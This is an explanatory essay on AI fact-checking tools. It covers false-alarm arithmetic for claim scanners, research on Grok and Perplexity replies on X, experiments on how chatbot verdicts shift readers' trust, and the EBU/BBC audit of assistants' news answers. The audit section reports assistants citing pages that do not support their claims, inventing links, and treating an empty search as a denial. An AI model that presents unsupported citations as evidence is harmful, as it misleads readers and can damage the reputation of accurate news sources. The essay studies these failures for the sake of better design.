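Errors that left-leaning and right-leaning raters share can pass easily. Suppose a contributor adds a note to the triage worker's post saying that the county's report shows a 40 percent rise and that the state regulator's figures agree. The note is neutral and links to an official document, and the two groups have no reason to disagree about scooters. The note would probably get a high intercept, and X would display a misleading correction under the only post that explains what is wrong with the statistic.

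## What happens when readers rely on automatic checks?

Most statements in a decent newspaper are true, so a checker that scans whole articles can be quite accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose articles have 40 claims each, 2 percent of claims are false, and the checker flags 90 percent of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones. The average article then has 0.8 false claims and 39.2 true ones. The checker raises 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 correct flags and 0.05 × 39.2 = 1.96 wrong ones, so about one flag in four is right.

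Even if the checker caught every false claim, the share of its flags that are right would rise only from 27 to 29 percent. That share depends much more on how often the checker flags true claims. For nine flags in ten to be right, it can wrongly flag only 0.08 claims for every 0.72 it flags correctly, which is 0.2 percent of the 39.2 true claims. The last column of the table assumes that the checker's errors are independent.

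| True claims wrongly flagged | Correct flags per article | Wrong flags per article | Share of flags that are right | Error-free articles with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 | 1.96 | 27% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.72 | 0.39 | 65% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 90% | 8% |

Answering a single question is easier, because people usually ask about claims they already doubt. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post somebody had questioned, it judged the post true 51.4 percent of the time. If half of the questioned claims are false, the checker that wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims is correct in 95 percent of its flags. A chatbot that seems reliable when people ask about claims they doubt could therefore raise too many false alarms when used as a scanner.

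The 2 percent share of false claims is an assumption, and the share would be higher on a rumour-filled forum than in a newspaper. If 10 percent of claims were false, two thirds of the flags would be right. The assumption that a model wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims may be too low for some models. GPT-5.4 mini failed to recognise about a third of the true claims in the PolitiFact test described earlier, and at that rate it would raise 13 wrong flags per article. Models probably do better on an ordinary sentence, such as one about which hospital serves a county, because PolitiFact's true claims are ones that somebody thought worth checking.

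### What people ask Grok and Perplexity

Users of X can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and get a public reply. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, analysed 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren used a model to classify a later sample of requests, and it labelled 24 percent as rhetorical or containing no question.

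People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. These ratings can't show how often each party posts falsehoods, because the questioned posts aren't a random sample of either party's posts, but they match earlier work that used professional fact-checkers and crowds.

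The bots often disagreed, but so did the human fact-checkers who rated a sample of 100 posts:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity, on posts that both rated | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

One bot called the claim true and the other false on 13.6 percent of the posts that both rated. The gap between Grok and the humans may not be real. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its developer interface did about as well as the humans, and the later version of the study that Wack and Warren cite found almost no gap.

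A reader can't easily check most of Grok's answers. Only 30 percent of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10 percent offered no evidence.

The answers also come late for most of a post's readers. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, found that users called on Grok a median of 5.2 hours after a conversation began. That is faster than the average Community Note, but often few people besides the person who asked see the reply. Grok's answers can also be wrong during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and contradictory answers from the first days of the war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views.

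Easy access to a bot may also lead people to write fewer checks. Indicator, an online publication, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed to the drop. Fewer human checks would also leave bots with less to find when they search for sources.

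### How checks change what readers believe

The best-known experiment on readers used a weak checker. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed Americans political headlines along with ChatGPT's assessment of each one. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, the experiment had 2,159 participants and 40 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines but only 15 percent of the true ones. It called 20 percent of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 65 percent.

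On average, people who saw ChatGPT's assessments were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They did worse on true headlines that ChatGPT had called false. DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT used was "now outdated" and that each participant saw only a single response from it.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran two similar experiments with a much better checker. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with web search, and rated it again. The researchers restricted each chatbot to either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and told it to adopt the matching political outlook. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The table gives the average change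 in trust, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

| The chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

The chatbots correctly labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines, so they helped far more often than they misled. But when a chatbot labelled a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct label raised it. Participants were less swayed when a chatbot labelled a false headline true.

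These figures make the false alarms from scanning look worse. If a flag in an article moved readers as much as these conversations did, the checker in the opening example would take away 0.72 × 0.78 = 0.6 points of trust from false claims in each article and 1.96 × 0.96 = 1.9 points from true ones. A red underline probably persuades less than a conversation, but there's no obvious reason why the effect would shrink proportionally more for wrong underlines than for right ones.

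The reported accuracy probably overstates how well the chatbots can check headlines. He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to consult such sites where possible, so a chatbot could often look up the answer. Participants also rated each headline twice, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it.

Participants moved towards a chatbot's verdict whether or not they shared its politics, although their trust in true headlines that went against their views rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. Renault and colleagues found more partisan division in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do, but when participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. This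 didn't happen with Perplexity. People may react more to their existing opinions of a brand than to a slant in its answer.

Relying on a checker could also weaken readers' own judgement, though the evidence is thin. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news headlines with images over four weeks and discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent during the conversations. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone right after the conversations, was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start.

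However, participants' unassisted accuracy before each session's conversations didn't change significantly, which is evidence against a lasting loss of skill. Fading interest could also explain some of the decline, since the researchers compared people with their own earlier scores. They had also removed the items that their chatbot got wrong, so participants had good reason to rely on it.

### Faults in answers about the news

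People also rely on chatbots for news. An Ofcom survey found that one in five Britons now uses AI to access it, as Ponsford (2026) reports in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. The largest assessment of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that they had collected from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025.

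| Assistant | Answers with any significant fault | Answers with a significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing faults included claims that the cited page didn't support, invented links, and answers with no source. Finland's Yle called some of them "ceremonial citations", references that make the text look researched without supporting it. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers. Answers about fast-moving events were the worst. Excluding sourcing faults, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

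One of Perplexity's answers wrongly treated an empty search as a denial. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the site of Georgia's public broadcaster and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

Gemini's result raises the average a great deal. For the other three assistants, the average share of answers with sourcing faults was 18 percent. The test itself may have contributed to Gemini's result, because every question included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often used phrases such as "according to CBC News" without a matching link. These 2025 products were improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant fault had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since its first study, published in February 2025.

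The EBU doesn't seem to have published newer figures. It was still citing those from 2025 in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same-day news test from February 2026 suggests that accuracy has improved, but it didn't rate sourcing the way the EBU did.

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), so few readers would notice a bad citation. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and that 42 percent would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. A faulty check could therefore damage the county paper's reputation even when its story is right.

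### Evidence, context or an editor

One remedy is to put the evidence where readers will see it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with a model's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that opened beside the claim. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people clicked only 10 to 28 percent of the time.

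Participants accepted 73 percent of the model's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones. Written explanations of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty didn't significantly change these rates, but people who got one opened less of the evidence. Since everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without it. The participants were also paid and had up to five minutes per claim, so they were more patient than most newspaper readers.

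If a scanner wrongly flagged 5 percent of true claims, even readers this careful would accept more wrong flags than correct ones. At the same acceptance rates, they would accept 0.70 wrong flags and 0.53 correct ones per article. Showing the evidence would raise the share of accepted flags that are right only from 27 to 43 percent, so the false-flag rate still has to come down.

The evidence also needs a named source. Warren and colleagues deliberately left the sources out, and participants tried to guess them from the format and language. Some found passages with statistics more credible, although they did not know who had produced the numbers. An exact figure from the wrong table could easily convince such readers.

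Giving context without a verdict, as the "Is this true?" extension tries to do, should limit the damage from wrong verdicts, but the support for this is indirect. When Warren and colleagues piloted their task in three sessions with no time limit, they saw people read the evidence and largely ignore the model's verdict, though so few sessions amount to little more than an anecdote. MIT News reports that Valdemar Danry, who worked on the four-week study, argues that chatbots that ask questions teach people to judge for themselves better than chatbots that supply answers, though they take more effort to use.

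However, context can itself affect readers' trust. In three of the four comparisons that He and colleagues made, the verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust, in one case by 0.63 points for true headlines. A context box under the Quay Street story could have the same effect if readers take it as a warning. Showing sources for every claim, including those the sources support, could avoid this. Wack and Warren cite research in which confirming accurate content strengthened people's belief in it, and a four-country experiment in which people engaged more readily with corrections framed as confirmations.

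When some false stories carry a warning, people find the stories without one more believable, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. This added trust would be reasonable in the opening example, where only 0.2 percent of the unflagged claims are false. It is less reasonable when a checker compares claims only with their cited sources, because it would not flag the claim of a 40 percent rise in scooter injuries.

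The third design sends the flags to an editor before publication. OpenErrata's developer estimated that a well-sourced check takes five minutes. At that rate, checking the 2.7 flags in an average article would take 13 minutes, or about 19 minutes for each real error found. Checking all 40 claims by hand would take more than three hours, or about 250 minutes per error. A newsroom can therefore tolerate a false-flag rate that would be too high for public underlines, because a wrong flag takes an editor only a few minutes to check and readers never see it.

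Editors can also be misled, as the participants in these experiments were. It may help if editors judge a flagged claim from the evidence before seeing the model's verdict, then compare the two. *Beyond AI advice* found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Judging the claim first takes longer than accepting or dismissing a flag, so a newsroom might reserve it for claims that could harm somebody if wrong.
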